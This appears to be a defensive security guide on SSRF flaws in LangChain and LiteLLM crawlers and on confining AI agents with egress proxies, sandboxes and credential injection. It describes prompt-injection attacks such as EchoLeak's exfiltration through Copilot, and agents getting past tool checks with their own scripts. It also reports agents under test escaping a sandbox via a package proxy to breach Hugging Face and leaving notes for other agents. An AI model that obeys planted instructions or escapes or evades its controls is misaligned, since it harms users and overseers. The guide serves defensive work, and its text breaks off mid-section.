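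A crawl is a loop around a queue of URLs:

```
queue = [start URL]
while the queue has entries and the crawl is within its limits:
    take one URL from the queue
    SCOPE CHECK: if the URL is out of scope, skip it
    fetch the URL without following redirects
    if the reply is a redirect, add its target to the queue
    if the reply is a sitemap, add the pages and sitemaps it lists
    if the reply is a page, save its text and add its links
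```

The scope check runs immediately before the fetch, so it covers every URL regardless of where the crawler found it. Developers often instead filter URLs when the crawler adds them to the queue. Every line of code that adds a URL must then apply the filter, and the filter still misses requests that never enter the queue, such as redirects the HTTP client follows automatically.

### The sitemap loader of 2023

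In 2023 LangChain's sitemap loader fetched every page that a sitemap listed, on any host, unless the developer supplied URL patterns to restrict it. Without them, anyone who could edit the sitemap could add an internal address, and the server would fetch it. This flaw is CVE-2023-46229.

LangChain fixed this in version 0.0.317 by adding the setting `restrict_to_same_domain`, which is on by default. The loader now skips a listed page unless the page's scheme, host and any port number match the sitemap's.

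Version 0.0.317 repaired the flaw in the sitemap loader. The fix, LangChain's *Sitemap specify default filter url*, changes only that loader and its tests. Tenable links to this fix but repeats the public description, which wrongly places the flaw in `recursive_url_loader.py`, the file for the link-following crawler. That error could lead an administrator to think version 0.0.317 fixed the crawler, which had a separate flaw that lasted until version 0.1.0.

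The new default does not apply to a local sitemap file, which has no domain to compare. The developer may well have downloaded the file from a website, and its entries are no more trustworthy for being stored locally. The optional patterns are then the only limit. LangChain warns developers to escape the dots in these patterns, since an unescaped dot matches any character. The code also matches each pattern from the start of the URL without requiring it to match the whole URL, so a pattern that ends with the host name also accepts longer host names that begin the same way. Adding a slash after the host name prevents this.

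The same-domain rule can also block legitimate pages. One of LangChain's tests read a sitemap from one host and kept only pages on a second host. LangChain switched the tests to a sitemap on the second host, probably because the new default would have dropped those pages. The one test it added checks the function that splits a URL into parts, and no test gave the loader a sitemap with an entry outside the domain.

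### Two crawlers that compared prefixes

The link-following crawler has a setting called `prevent_outside`, also on by default. NVD's *CVE-2024-0243 Detail* describes a crawl of `https://example.com` that downloaded a file from a different host despite this setting. That host's name begins with `example.com`, and according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-0243*, the crawler checked only whether each link began with the start URL.

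SentinelOne adds that an attacker could link to arbitrary hosts. A URL can contain a user name before the host, so a link could begin with the text of the start URL and still lead directly to an internal address. An attacker could also register a longer host name with the same beginning and point it at an internal machine. A start URL with a slash after the host name should have blocked both kinds of link, but a developer could not tell from the setting's name that the slash mattered.

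OSV's *Server-side Request Forgery In Recursive URL Loader* (2024) lists 0.1.0 as the fixed version, but that fix covered only the Python edition of LangChain. The JavaScript edition has its own crawler, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) reported the same prefix comparison there. The JavaScript setting, `preventOutside`, was also on by default. The crawler didn't check for private or reserved addresses either, so nothing else blocked a link to an internal machine once it passed the comparison.

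Docker's *CVE-2026-26019* describes two changes in version 1.1.14 of the JavaScript package. The crawler now parses both URLs and compares their origins (scheme, host and port). It also now validates the destination of every fetch to keep requests away from internal addresses.

### Redirects after the check

The second change had a gap, which became public as CVE-2026-27795 on 25 February 2026, two weeks after the prefix flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026), the crawler validated a URL and then passed it to a fetch function that followed redirects without validating their targets. A public URL could therefore pass the check and redirect the crawler to a metadata endpoint.

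Version 1.1.18 turns off automatic redirects. The crawler now validates each redirect target before requesting it, and stops after a maximum number of redirects.

For redirect targets, OSV mentions only the validation against internal addresses, not the comparison of origins. If that is the whole fix, a redirect can still send the crawler to another public site. That would not expose an internal service, but text from an unapproved site would enter the index, and that text could contain a prompt injection.

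NVD's *CVE-2026-27795 Detail* lists the flaw as affecting versions before 1.1.8 but gives 1.1.18 as the version to upgrade to. The lower number cannot be right, because the flaw bypasses a protection that LangChain introduced in 1.1.14. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) lists every version before 1.1.18 as affected, and OSV gives 1.1.17 as the last affected version. NVD probably dropped a digit. A scanner that relied on the 1.1.8 figure would wrongly pass versions 1.1.8 to 1.1.17.

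### Nested sitemaps that skipped the filter

The newest flaw again concerns Python and the 2023 repair. VulnCheck's *langchain-community SitemapLoader Does Not Apply restrict_to_same_domain to Nested Sitemap Index Entries* (2026) appeared on 20 August 2026 as CVE-2026-72848. George Chen reported the problem, which had been public since 12 July.

The sitemap loader handles page entries and nested sitemaps in separate loops, and the 2023 repair added the domain comparison only to the loop for pages. The loop for nested sitemaps fetches each address without comparing domains, applying the developer's optional patterns, or checking for private, loopback or link-local destinations. Someone who controls the courier's sitemap could therefore add a nested entry with an internal address, and the shop's server would request it even with `restrict_to_same_domain` on.

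In the meantime, LangChain had worked on a flaw that let a sitemap listing itself send the loader into endless recursion and crash it. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-118* (2024) describes the flaw, and Vulners' *Denial of service in langchain-community* lists versions below 0.2.5 as affected. The current code counts how deeply sitemaps are nested and stops at ten levels by default. The line that passes on this count is directly below the unchecked fetch.

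Based on the source code, the loader can disclose data from an internal reply only in an unusual case, although VulnCheck writes that the reply's content appears in the documents the loader returns. After fetching a nested address, the loader keeps only the page entries on the sitemap's own domain and discards the rest of the reply. An administrative page or a set of cloud credentials contains no such entries, so nothing from it reaches the index. For even its dates and priorities to appear in a document's metadata, an internal reply would have to be in sitemap format and list pages on the attacker's site.

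The request itself can still change data or reveal that a service is listening. VulnCheck's record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which found that a proof of concept exists and that attackers could automate the attack.

Nobody has released a fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-72848* (2026) lists 0.4.2 as the last affected version and no fixed version, and LangChain (2026) lists 0.4.2, from 22 May, as the latest release. The source code on LangChain's reference site still has the unchecked fetch.

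A repair also looks unlikely. NVD's *CVE-2026-72848 Detail* marks the flaw "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning that support for the product ended before the flaw received its identifier. LangChain is winding down the package that contains both Python crawlers. In the LangChain forum thread *Langchain-community sunset*, Aashishkumar-07 asked what to do about bugs now that the project accepts no contributions, and other users recommended maintaining a private copy with one's own fixes. LangChain is also winding down the JavaScript package, so the next flaw in that crawler may go unrepaired too.

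A team that still depends on the sitemap loader can replace its parsing function and apply the domain comparison to nested sitemaps. This closes the reported vulnerability, but the comparison doesn't check which address a host name resolves to, and the loader's own code never checks where a redirect leads. For most teams, writing a short program to read the sitemap and sending every request through a fetching function that performs these checks is probably less work than maintaining a copy of the package.

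### Why the severity scores differ

These flaws stem from similar mistakes, but their scores vary widely. The scores in the table use version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage exploiting it would do.

| Flaw | Score out of 10 | What the attacker needs | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python crawler, prefixes | 3.7 | Local access, high privileges, another person's action | Little |
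| JavaScript crawler, prefixes | 4.1 | Low privileges, another person's action | Little |
| JavaScript crawler, redirects | 4.1 | Low privileges, another person's action | Little |
| Python sitemap loader, nested sitemaps | 8.6 | Network access only | Much |

DevGuard lists a score of 3.7, based on the assumption that the attacker has local access to the affected machine. That assumption is strange because attackers exploit this flaw by putting a link on a website.

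Much of the difference between the scores comes from guesses about what the crawler's host can reach, because people who score a library don't know where others will run it. If the JavaScript redirect flaw exposed much data instead of little, and nothing else changed, its CVSS score would be 6.8 instead of 4.1. Docker points out that the JavaScript crawler is exploitable wherever it can reach a metadata endpoint or internal services, which includes most cloud deployments. On an isolated machine with no cloud role, the same flaw would expose almost nothing.

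Corgea's *Open WebUI* describes a page loader in that application which, like LangChain's, checked the first URL but followed redirects without checking them. The flaw's score of 7.7 is higher than that of LangChain's, perhaps because scorers can see more clearly who can submit URLs to a finished application and what happens to the replies.

The score should also depend on whether the attacker sees the reply. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42667* (2026) describes a flaw in Crawlee, a crawling library unrelated to LangChain. Crawlee fetched internal addresses that it found in a sitemap or in `robots.txt`, a file that gives crawlers instructions and can list a site's sitemaps. Positive Technologies calls the flaw blind, meaning that the attacker doesn't see the reply, and lists a CVSS version 4 score of 2.3. LangChain's nested-sitemap flaw has a score of 7.7 under the same version because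 VulnCheck assumes that the attacker does see the reply. If the loader normally discards the reply, as its code indicates, low exposure is the better description, and the version 3 score would fall from 8.6 to 5.8.

Neither score includes changes to data, although a blind request can cause them. An operator deciding how quickly to respond therefore needs to know not just the score but also which services the crawler's machine can reach and which of those act on a plain GET request.

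### A crawler that stays in scope

The shop should write down the scope separately from the start URL. For the help site, the scope would be `https`, the exact host `help.courier.example` and port 443. If the courier shared the host with other companies, the scope would also include a path ending in a slash. A separate scope also works for a sitemap on the local disk, and it doesn't change if the start page redirects to a new host.

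All requests, including those for nested sitemaps, redirect targets and `robots.txt`, should go through one function that checks the scope and runs the full validation described in "Checking where a URL leads". The code that reads pages and sitemaps should only add URLs to the queue and have no way to fetch anything itself, so that a developer who later adds support for another kind of list cannot forget the check.

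The crawler should run on a network with no route to the metadata endpoint or to internal services, except perhaps the storage where it saves text. LangChain has given similar advice since the 2023 fix, and also recommends controlling who can submit crawling requests. If the shop also wants to index its staff handbook on an internal server, a second crawler with no internet access can copy it into a separate index. Answers to customers then never draw on the handbook, and a tampered public page cannot control where the second crawler goes.

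Limits on depth, size and time contain problems within the scope. LangChain's link-following crawler stops at a depth of two by default, but a depth limit does little by itself because the number of requests can multiply at every level. If each sitemap lists ten others, following them ten levels deep takes more than eleven billion requests. A single sitemap that lists itself ten times has the same effect unless the crawler records which URLs it has already fetched, which LangChain's sitemap loader doesn't do. The shop's crawler should keep such a record and cap the number of requests, the size of each reply after decompression and the total amount of text.

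A crawler needs a time limit for the whole crawl as well as for each request. LangChain's link-following crawler times out each request after ten seconds by default. If it fetched 10,000 pages one after another and each arrived just before that deadline, the crawl would take almost 28 hours. When the crawler reaches a limit, it should report which one and leave the previous night's index in place, so that customers don't get answers based on only part of the help site.

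Developers can test the crawler against a small site of their own. The site should contain a link to a longer host name that begins with the approved one, a redirect out of scope, a nested sitemap on another host, and a sitemap that lists itself. They should check the network log for forbidden requests, because a loader with LangChain's nested-sitemap flaw can send a request to an internal service and still return only pages from the approved site.

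## Enforcing the list with egress proxies and sandboxes

LangChain's sitemap loader had a domain rule, but one loop in its code never applied it. An operator can't find every such gap in every library, but can make all outgoing requests pass through one point that enforces the allow-list. This requires a sandbox, which restricts the files and network destinations a program can use, and an egress proxy, an intermediary that all outgoing requests must pass through and that can refuse them.

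### Requests that bypass the tool's check

Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent, a model that writes programs and runs them. Its page-fetching tool checks every URL against the allow-list. The agent writes a script to test the order service, and the script opens its own connection to an address the tool would have blocked. The script never calls the fetching tool, so nothing checks the address.

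According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, an application can inspect a tool call and its arguments before the call runs, but it can't see or control what a separate process does once it has started. Attackers often exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. Operating-system restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA adds that many products sandbox only command-line tools, so hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) and the start-up commands of local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

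Libraries can also send requests that developers don't expect. Applications often count the tokens in a message, for example to stay within a budget. The count for an image can depend on its size, so a LangChain function for OpenAI models downloaded the image to measure it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026), the function accepted any URL, including internal ones, and an application might call it from logging or budgeting code without running the model. A check on tool calls would have missed the download because it didn't involve a tool call.

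This flaw is CVE-2026-26013. OSV rates it only 3.7 out of 10, because the attacker doesn't see the reply and anything other than an image fails to load. The fix blocks private and metadata addresses, limits the download to 50 MB and lets developers turn image fetching off.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-26013* (2026) lists 1.2.11 as the fixed version of LangChain. That is a version of the package `langchain-core`, but the faulty function is in `langchain-openai`, which, according to OSV, LangChain patched in version 1.1.9. A team that upgraded only `langchain-core` would probably still have the old function.

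GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (April 2026) reports that the repaired function allowed DNS rebinding because it checked the URL and then looked up the host name again for the download. OSV had suggested a network rule against requests to private addresses as a workaround for the first flaw. That rule would also have covered the second flaw, except for requests to the machine's own loopback address.

LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications one API for models from many companies, had a more serious problem. It can ingest documents for RAG from an address given in a request's `file_url` field. Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, found in April 2026 that LiteLLM fetched any address in that field, even when the request used an ordinary user's key. In Escape's test, one request reached a server that Escape controlled, and error messages showed that LiteLLM had also tried to contact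 a loopback address and the cloud metadata address.

LiteLLM already had a check against user-supplied addresses, but it looked for only two field names at the top level of a request, so it missed `file_url` and anything nested deeper. An advisory reproduced by NixOS confirms that the checks missed nested fields and lists 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 as the fixed versions, but the fields it names set routing and credentials and don't include `file_url`. LiteLLM's notes for version 1.84.0 describe blocking risky fields in a different part of the request, the `vector_store` settings for ingestion. Escape writes that LiteLLM confirmed the flaw and was already tracking it, but it's unclear from these notices which version fixes `file_url`.

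A gateway has to send requests, so its operator can't cut it off from the network, but it usually needs to reach only a few model providers and perhaps a document store. A network rule that permits only those hosts would stop a request to any other machine, whichever field contained the address.

### One way out of the sandbox

The operator can build the arrangement in five steps.

1. Remove every direct route out of the sandbox. Many programs use a proxy if an environment variable tells them to, but a program can ignore the variable. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, gives each sandbox its own network with a single link to the proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, a process that ignores the variable can still reach only the proxy.
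2. Run the proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy compares each destination with the allow-list, looks up the host name, refuses internal addresses and makes the connection itself.
3. Write separate rules for each workload. The shop's crawler needs the courier's help site, and the coding agent needs the code repository. With a shared list, a tampered help page could send the crawler to the repository. OpenShell's rules go further and name the program that may use each destination.
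4. Log every request, with the workload, the destination and the decision. Besides revealing attacks, refused requests show which entries are missing.
5. Return a clear refusal. OpenShell can answer with status code 403 ("Forbidden") and a description of the rule that the request broke. If the proxy silently dropped the request, the agent might take this for a network fault and keep trying.

OpenShell identifies the calling program by reading the kernel's record of the file that the process is running. It also computes a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of that file on first use and refuses the connection if the hash later changes. This stops an agent from replacing an approved program mid-session, but doesn't help if someone replaced the program before its first use.

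DNS needs similar restrictions, since a lookup can carry a secret out. NVIDIA recommends permitting only trusted DNS servers, but these normally forward queries for unfamiliar names to the domain owner's server. It is safer to let only the proxy look up names, and only after checking them against the list.

Loopback traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. A sandbox with its own network has its own loopback interface, so a script inside it that connects to 127.0.0.1 reaches the sandbox, not the host machine. Operators should avoid running anything sensitive in the same sandbox as the agent, because the proxy can't protect it.

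The agent must also be unable to change the rules. NVIDIA advises blocking an agent from writing to its own configuration files, without letting the user approve exceptions. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent add the attacker's host to the list and then connect to it.

### What a proxy can read in encrypted traffic

When a program requests an `https` page through a proxy, it first asks the proxy to connect to a host and port. It then encrypts the request, including the method, path, headers and body. The proxy can refuse the connection, but if it allows it, it can't read the data it relays.

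Some proxies intercept connections without the program's cooperation. They can usually read the host name from the start of the encrypted connection, where the program includes it so that the server can choose the right certificate. Vercel filters traffic from its sandboxes this way, and rejects connections to forbidden hosts before the program has sent any data.

A program can hide its true destination from a proxy through domain fronting, in which it names an approved host at the start of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same hosting company serves both, it may deliver the request to the second. Docker warns that its proxy for agent sandboxes may miss domain fronting, and calls this limitation inherent to HTTPS proxying. However, a proxy that decrypts the request can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ.

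The proxy decrypts traffic by posing as the destination server. It presents its own certificate for the host name, and the program accepts the certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority. The proxy reads the request, checks it and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Both Cloudflare and OpenShell create a new authority for each sandbox, so a key stolen from one doesn't expose the traffic of the others.

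Suppose the coding agent may read `/v1/orders/` on `orders.shop.example` but not `/v1/customers/`. A proxy that relays traffic without decrypting it has to permit both or neither. A decrypting proxy can enforce the path restriction and also limit the agent to GET requests.

Decryption exposes passwords and customer data to the proxy, so the operator has to secure the proxy and keep such data out of its logs. Programs with their own list of trusted authorities reject the proxy's certificates until someone reconfigures them. A few services also require a certificate from the client, and OpenShell's operators have to turn decryption off for these. In LangChain's sandboxes, the proxy checks the destination of every outgoing connection but decrypts only traffic to hosts for which the operator has written a rule that needs it.

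Decrypting traffic doesn't by itself restrict requests. OpenShell decrypts traffic by default, but an ordinary entry in its list restricts only the host, port and program. To limit methods and paths, the operator has to turn on request inspection and write rules. Even then, OpenShell starts in an audit mode that logs violations but still forwards the requests. This helps the operator find mistakes in new rules, but the rules don't block any requests until the operator switches to enforcement.

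### What each system permits by default

The table compares three vendors' systems as they work before an operator changes the settings.

| System | Unlisted destinations | Most specific rule available | Gap in the default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's agent sandbox | Refused | Host name | The agent runs without restrictions if the sandbox can't start |
| Cloudflare Containers | Permitted | Anything in the request | Custom rules don't see `https` requests |
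| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Permitted | Anything in the request | Custom rules see only web traffic |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Refused | Program, host, method and path | Violations of method and path rules appear in the log but go through |

Cloudflare's rules are short programs called outbound Workers, which run on the same machine as the container but outside it. *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), which introduced them in April, gives an example that refuses every request except GET. A Worker can also apply different rules to each sandbox. Because a Worker is code, it can check almost anything, but it can also have bugs.

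Cloudflare's Containers and Sandboxes permit all internet access by default. An operator can turn off access or write an allow-list. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (Cloudflare, 2026) explains that setting `allowedHosts` makes the system refuse every host that isn't on the list.

According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, outbound Workers receive `https` requests from a Container only if the developer turns on interception. If a developer copies the GET-only rule without turning on interception, an encrypted POST request can leave unchecked. Cloudflare turns interception on by default for Sandboxes.

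Neither product sends traffic on ports other than 80 and 443 to outbound Workers. In one Cloudflare example, a sandbox downloads software packages from approved hosts and then switches to the `noHttp` rule for the rest of its work. Restricting access after the download is a good idea, because a planted instruction that the agent reads later would have no open network to use. But `noHttp` blocks only web traffic and the example leaves general internet access on, so under the documented rules a program could still connect to an outside server on another port. Setting `enableInternet` to false closes this gap.

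### GitLab's permanent entries and its fallback

GitLab's agents carry out tasks called flows, which run as jobs on machines called runners. A component from Anthropic, the Sandbox Runtime, intercepts their network requests and compares the destinations with a list. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* names four kinds of destination that an administrator can't remove:

- `localhost`;
- `host.docker.internal`, a name that usually leads from a container to the machine hosting it;
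- the domain of the organisation's GitLab installation, which for customers of the public service means `gitlab.com` and everything under it;
- the domain of the service that coordinates the flows.

The last two are hard to avoid, because a flow has to fetch code and report its progress. The runner's operator needs to attend to the first two. If the host machine has an unauthenticated administrative service that accepts connections from containers, GitLab's list won't stop a flow from reaching it, but a firewall on the host can.

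In GitLab, administrators can add a prepared list of well over a hundred domains for package registries and development tools. GitLab leaves this list off by default and warns that a flow could use these domains to send data out. According to InfoQ (2026), permitted services become part of the agent's attack surface.

In flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's permitted domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, it ignores those additions but still applies any extra blocks, so a project can only tighten the policy. Another setting permits all Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. The domain list doesn't filter this traffic, so GitLab also keeps the setting off by default.

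These rules apply only if the sandbox starts. If the Sandbox Runtime is missing or lacks the required privileges, GitLab runs the flow without it and writes a warning in the job log. The flow can then reach any destination the runner can. Engineers call this failing open, whereas a system that fails closed would stop the flow.

GitLab presumably chose to fail open so that developers could keep working. This is a poor default for a security control, because nobody has a reason to read the log of a successful job. A team that builds its own container image and forgets to install the runtime would lose every network restriction without seeing an error.

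An administrator, or the owner of a top-level group, can select the setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The job then fails, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off. But GitLab checks only that a command named `srt` is present. A project that supplies its own image or set-up script decides what that command does, and GitLab acknowledges that the requirement can't guarantee isolation there. It also recommends restricting outgoing traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner. The firewall works whether or not the sandbox starts, so it is a better place for rules that must always apply, such as blocking the metadata endpoint.

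OpenShell makes a similar compromise for files. If the machine's kernel doesn't support its file restrictions, the sandbox starts without them unless the operator requires them. Its network isolation is always on.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

A coding agent often needs to authenticate, for instance to read a private code repository. The simplest method is to put a token in an environment variable, where every script the agent runs can read it. The agent might then print the token in a log or send it out after reading a planted instruction.

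With credential injection, the proxy holds the token instead of the sandbox. The agent sends its request to the repository without a credential. The proxy checks the destination, adds the token to the headers and forwards the request, and only the reply returns to the sandbox. The operator can replace the token without touching the sandbox. For an `https` request, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic because the headers are encrypted.

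Cloudflare compares injection with short-lived tokens that the agent obtains by proving its identity. They limit how long a stolen token is useful, but many services don't support them. Injection works with an ordinary long-lived token and never exposes it.

The agent can still use the token's authority. If the token can delete repositories and the proxy adds it to every request, a planted instruction can make the agent delete one without seeing the token. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The operator should therefore use a token with few permissions and have the proxy add it only to requests that use the methods and paths the agent needs.

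The proxy can still expose the token in two ways. If it follows a redirect itself, it may send the token to another host, so it should return the redirect to the sandbox and make the next request go through the full check. The operator also shouldn't add credentials for any page that repeats the request's headers in its reply, as some diagnostic pages do, because the agent could read the token there.

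### Who approves a new destination

A strict list soon blocks something useful. The system can ask a person to approve the new destination, but NVIDIA warns of habituation, in which users who see many such requests start approving them without reading. It recommends narrow allow-lists that cover routine destinations, so that requests are rare, and a company-wide deny-list that no user can override.

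NVIDIA's guidance and its OpenShell product differ on how long an approval should last. The guidance says that systems should never store approvals for reuse, because an attacker can exploit a permission the user granted earlier for a good reason. OpenShell, however, adds an approved destination to the sandbox's policy, where it stays through restarts until someone destroys the sandbox.

Asking for approval every time means more prompts, which people learn to approve out of habit, while storing the answer adds destinations to the list after only a quick decision. A reasonable compromise is to approve an unusual destination for one request only. If the agent needs it regularly, somebody can review it properly and add it to the list with an owner and a purpose.

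GitLab supports this kind of review by keeping a project's list in a configuration file protected by branch rules and code-change approvals, as its *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains. A colleague can then examine a new destination when no task is waiting for the answer. GitLab's sandbox lets a flow write to the project's working directory, so reviewers should look for changes to the configuration file in any code an agent submits.

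Reviewers also need to know what the system has refused. GitLab's planning document *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* sets the goal of logging blocked attempts and showing them to users so they can adjust the list. If a system asks for approval during a task, it should show the host, method and path as the proxy recorded them, because the model's own explanation may repeat an attacker's text. The shop's crawler runs at night, when nobody is available to approve requests, so its proxy should refuse unlisted destinations.

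### Four test requests

The shop can test the arrangement by running a small program inside the sandbox. The program should send the requests directly, because a model might decline to send one, which would hide a missing rule.

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Permitted: a page on `track.courier.example` | The page arrives, and the proxy logs the request as permitted |
| Unlisted: a page on a server that the shop controls but hasn't approved | The proxy refuses and logs the request, and the server receives nothing |
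| Internal: an approved test name that resolves to a private address | The proxy refuses after looking up the name, and a listener at the address receives nothing |
| Redirected: a page on an approved test host that redirects to the unlisted server | The first request succeeds, and the proxy refuses the second |

The internal test needs a listed name, because the proxy would refuse a request for an unlisted one at the first check, leaving the address check untested. The redirect test may also reveal legitimate services that need another entry. Tinfoil, whose containers have no internet access by default, tells developers to list every host that a request may contact, including redirect targets.

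Testers should rely on the receiving machines' logs rather than on error messages or delays. When Escape tested LiteLLM, one request aimed at the metadata address hung for five seconds and looked like a successful attack, but LiteLLM had rejected it before trying to fetch anything.

Finally, the testers should stop the proxy and repeat all four requests. All of them should fail, including the permitted one. They should also start a job without the sandbox component and confirm that the job doesn't run. Afterwards they should remove the test names from the list.

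## What an approved endpoint can itself reach and pass on

An egress proxy controls which services the shop's coding agent can contact, but those services also make their own connections. For example, a package proxy downloads software libraries from the internet and keeps copies for a company's developers. If the agent can make the package proxy fetch something else, it can indirectly reach a server that the allow-list was meant to block. Approving a service therefore also exposes the shop to whatever someone can make that service do.

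### Listed and reachable destinations

Suppose the agent's allow-list has a single entry, the package proxy at `packages.shop.internal`. The proxy downloads libraries from the internet and keeps its user accounts in a database on the private network. In the graph below, each arrow is a connection the network permits.

```
coding agent ---> package proxy ---> internet
                        |
                        +----------> internal database
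```

| Destination | On the agent's list | Within the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Yes | Directly |
| Internet | No | Through the package proxy |
| Internal database | No | Through the package proxy |

To find the reachable destinations, the operator starts at the agent and follows every connection until no new destinations turn up. If the agent can reach a database server that can contact a backup system, the backup system belongs in the table too.

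The result is a worst case, because in ordinary use the package proxy requests only libraries, from sources its administrator chose. An SSRF flaw may let an attacker make it request any URL, and an attacker who takes it over completely can use every connection it has. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that operators tend to overlook this because they usually judge an entry by what data could leave through it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their sandbox through a package proxy they had permission to contact, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

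Some routes run through files the agent changes, without the agent making a network connection. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes attacks in which a coding agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. For instance, the shop's agent might edit a build script that a separate build server runs with full internet access. The graph needs an arrow from the agent to the build server, even though the agent never connects to it.

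A service that several sandboxes can write to also connects them to each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions cases during training in which agents wrote notes into shared infrastructure and other agents later found them. An agent that has read a malicious page could pass on the page's instructions in the same way.

### Securing the package proxy

The simplest defence is to remove the entry from the allow-list. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". An operator can install the libraries before the agent starts. This works well for a test with fixed requirements, but less well for a coding agent, which often finds halfway through a task that it needs another library.

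If the agent does need the package proxy, the operator should expose only the routes the agent uses. GitLab points out that a software build only downloads files, so it has no reason to call routes for administration, configuration or renewing credentials. The shop can put a filter in front of the proxy that accepts GET requests for package files and refuses everything else. A flaw in an administrative route is then much harder to exploit from the sandbox. The filter also refuses uploads, so agents can't leave each other messages by publishing packages.

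Turning off unused features helps for the same reason. The August 2026 security advisories from JFrog, which makes the package proxy Artifactory, include a flaw in how Artifactory's Terraform repositories make outbound requests. If the shop doesn't use Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, it can disable these repositories and no longer depend on their code being safe.

Next, the operator should limit the package proxy's outgoing traffic to the registries it serves. In the graph, this replaces the arrow to the whole internet with arrows to a few hosts. The rule belongs in a firewall outside the proxy, since an attacker who controls a machine can usually change the rules on it. The proxy's database access needs a limit too, so the shop can give it an account that can read only the proxy's own tables, and keep the payroll records on another server.

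OpenAI is making similar changes to its research systems. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, direct or through another service, except to a cached service that certain tasks need. Two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, restrict where these workloads can connect. The second layer helps when the first has a mistake, provided the two don't share the same configuration, because two firewalls using the same faulty list would both let the same request through.

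A package proxy is relatively easy to monitor because its normal traffic is so repetitive. GitLab describes short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed, and recommends alerts for anything else:

- a connection that stays open;
- large amounts of data moving outwards;
- a run of requests for packages that don't exist;
- any call to an administrative route.

Somebody also has to respond to the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the July breach and failed to act on them. For severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An operator could use the same rule for network alerts. It will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but pausing a build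 does less harm than leaving an intruder on the network for another night.

GitLab's last recommendation is to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. The shop should require a login from every caller on all its internal services. On those an untrusted workload can reach, it should also remove default accounts and install security updates as quickly as it would on its public website.

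JFrog calls the speed of repair the leading factor in security, and notes that updates take more effort for customers who run the software themselves. JFrog also sells a hosted version, so it has a commercial reason to stress this. Updating quickly is sound advice for known flaws, but there is no update for a flaw that nobody has reported. The limits on routes and outgoing traffic still help in that case, because they don't depend on knowing where the flaw is.

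### EchoLeak and the permitted exit

An approved domain can also carry data out, even if the attacker never gains access to a machine. This was demonstrated in 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw, which the security company Aim Security discovered.

The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's application loaded the image automatically, so the employee didn't have to click.

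Microsoft guarded against this with a content security policy, which lists the hosts from which a web page may load images and other content. Copilot's policy did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses to create previews. The application sent its request to Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams forwarded it to the attacker's server with the confidential details in the address.

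Microsoft could have prevented this leak by having the preview service refuse addresses outside an approved set, or by allowing images only from hosts that store the images themselves. A check on Copilot's tool calls would probably have missed the leak, because the application that displayed the answer made the request.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. The attack worked on a real product, but they report no evidence that anyone used it outside the research.

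In EchoLeak, the request went out indirectly, through Teams, but the attacker gained much less than control of a server. Preventing that kind of harm requires different defences from preventing a server takeover.

| | Access to infrastructure | Loss of data |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | A position from which to send more requests | A copy of what the assistant could read |
| What the approved service does | Sends requests or runs code for the attacker | Delivers data to a place the attacker can read |
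| Whether the service needs a flaw | Usually | Often not |
| What limits the damage | The service's own network connections and permissions | The data in the assistant's reach and the accounts that can receive it |

Monitoring is also less effective against data loss than against an intruder exploring a package proxy, who tends to produce failed requests and unusual connections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when a poisoned document leads an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised API call.

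### Domains that many customers share

A host name identifies a service, but many services keep the data of thousands of customers under one name. If anyone can open an account, so can an attacker.

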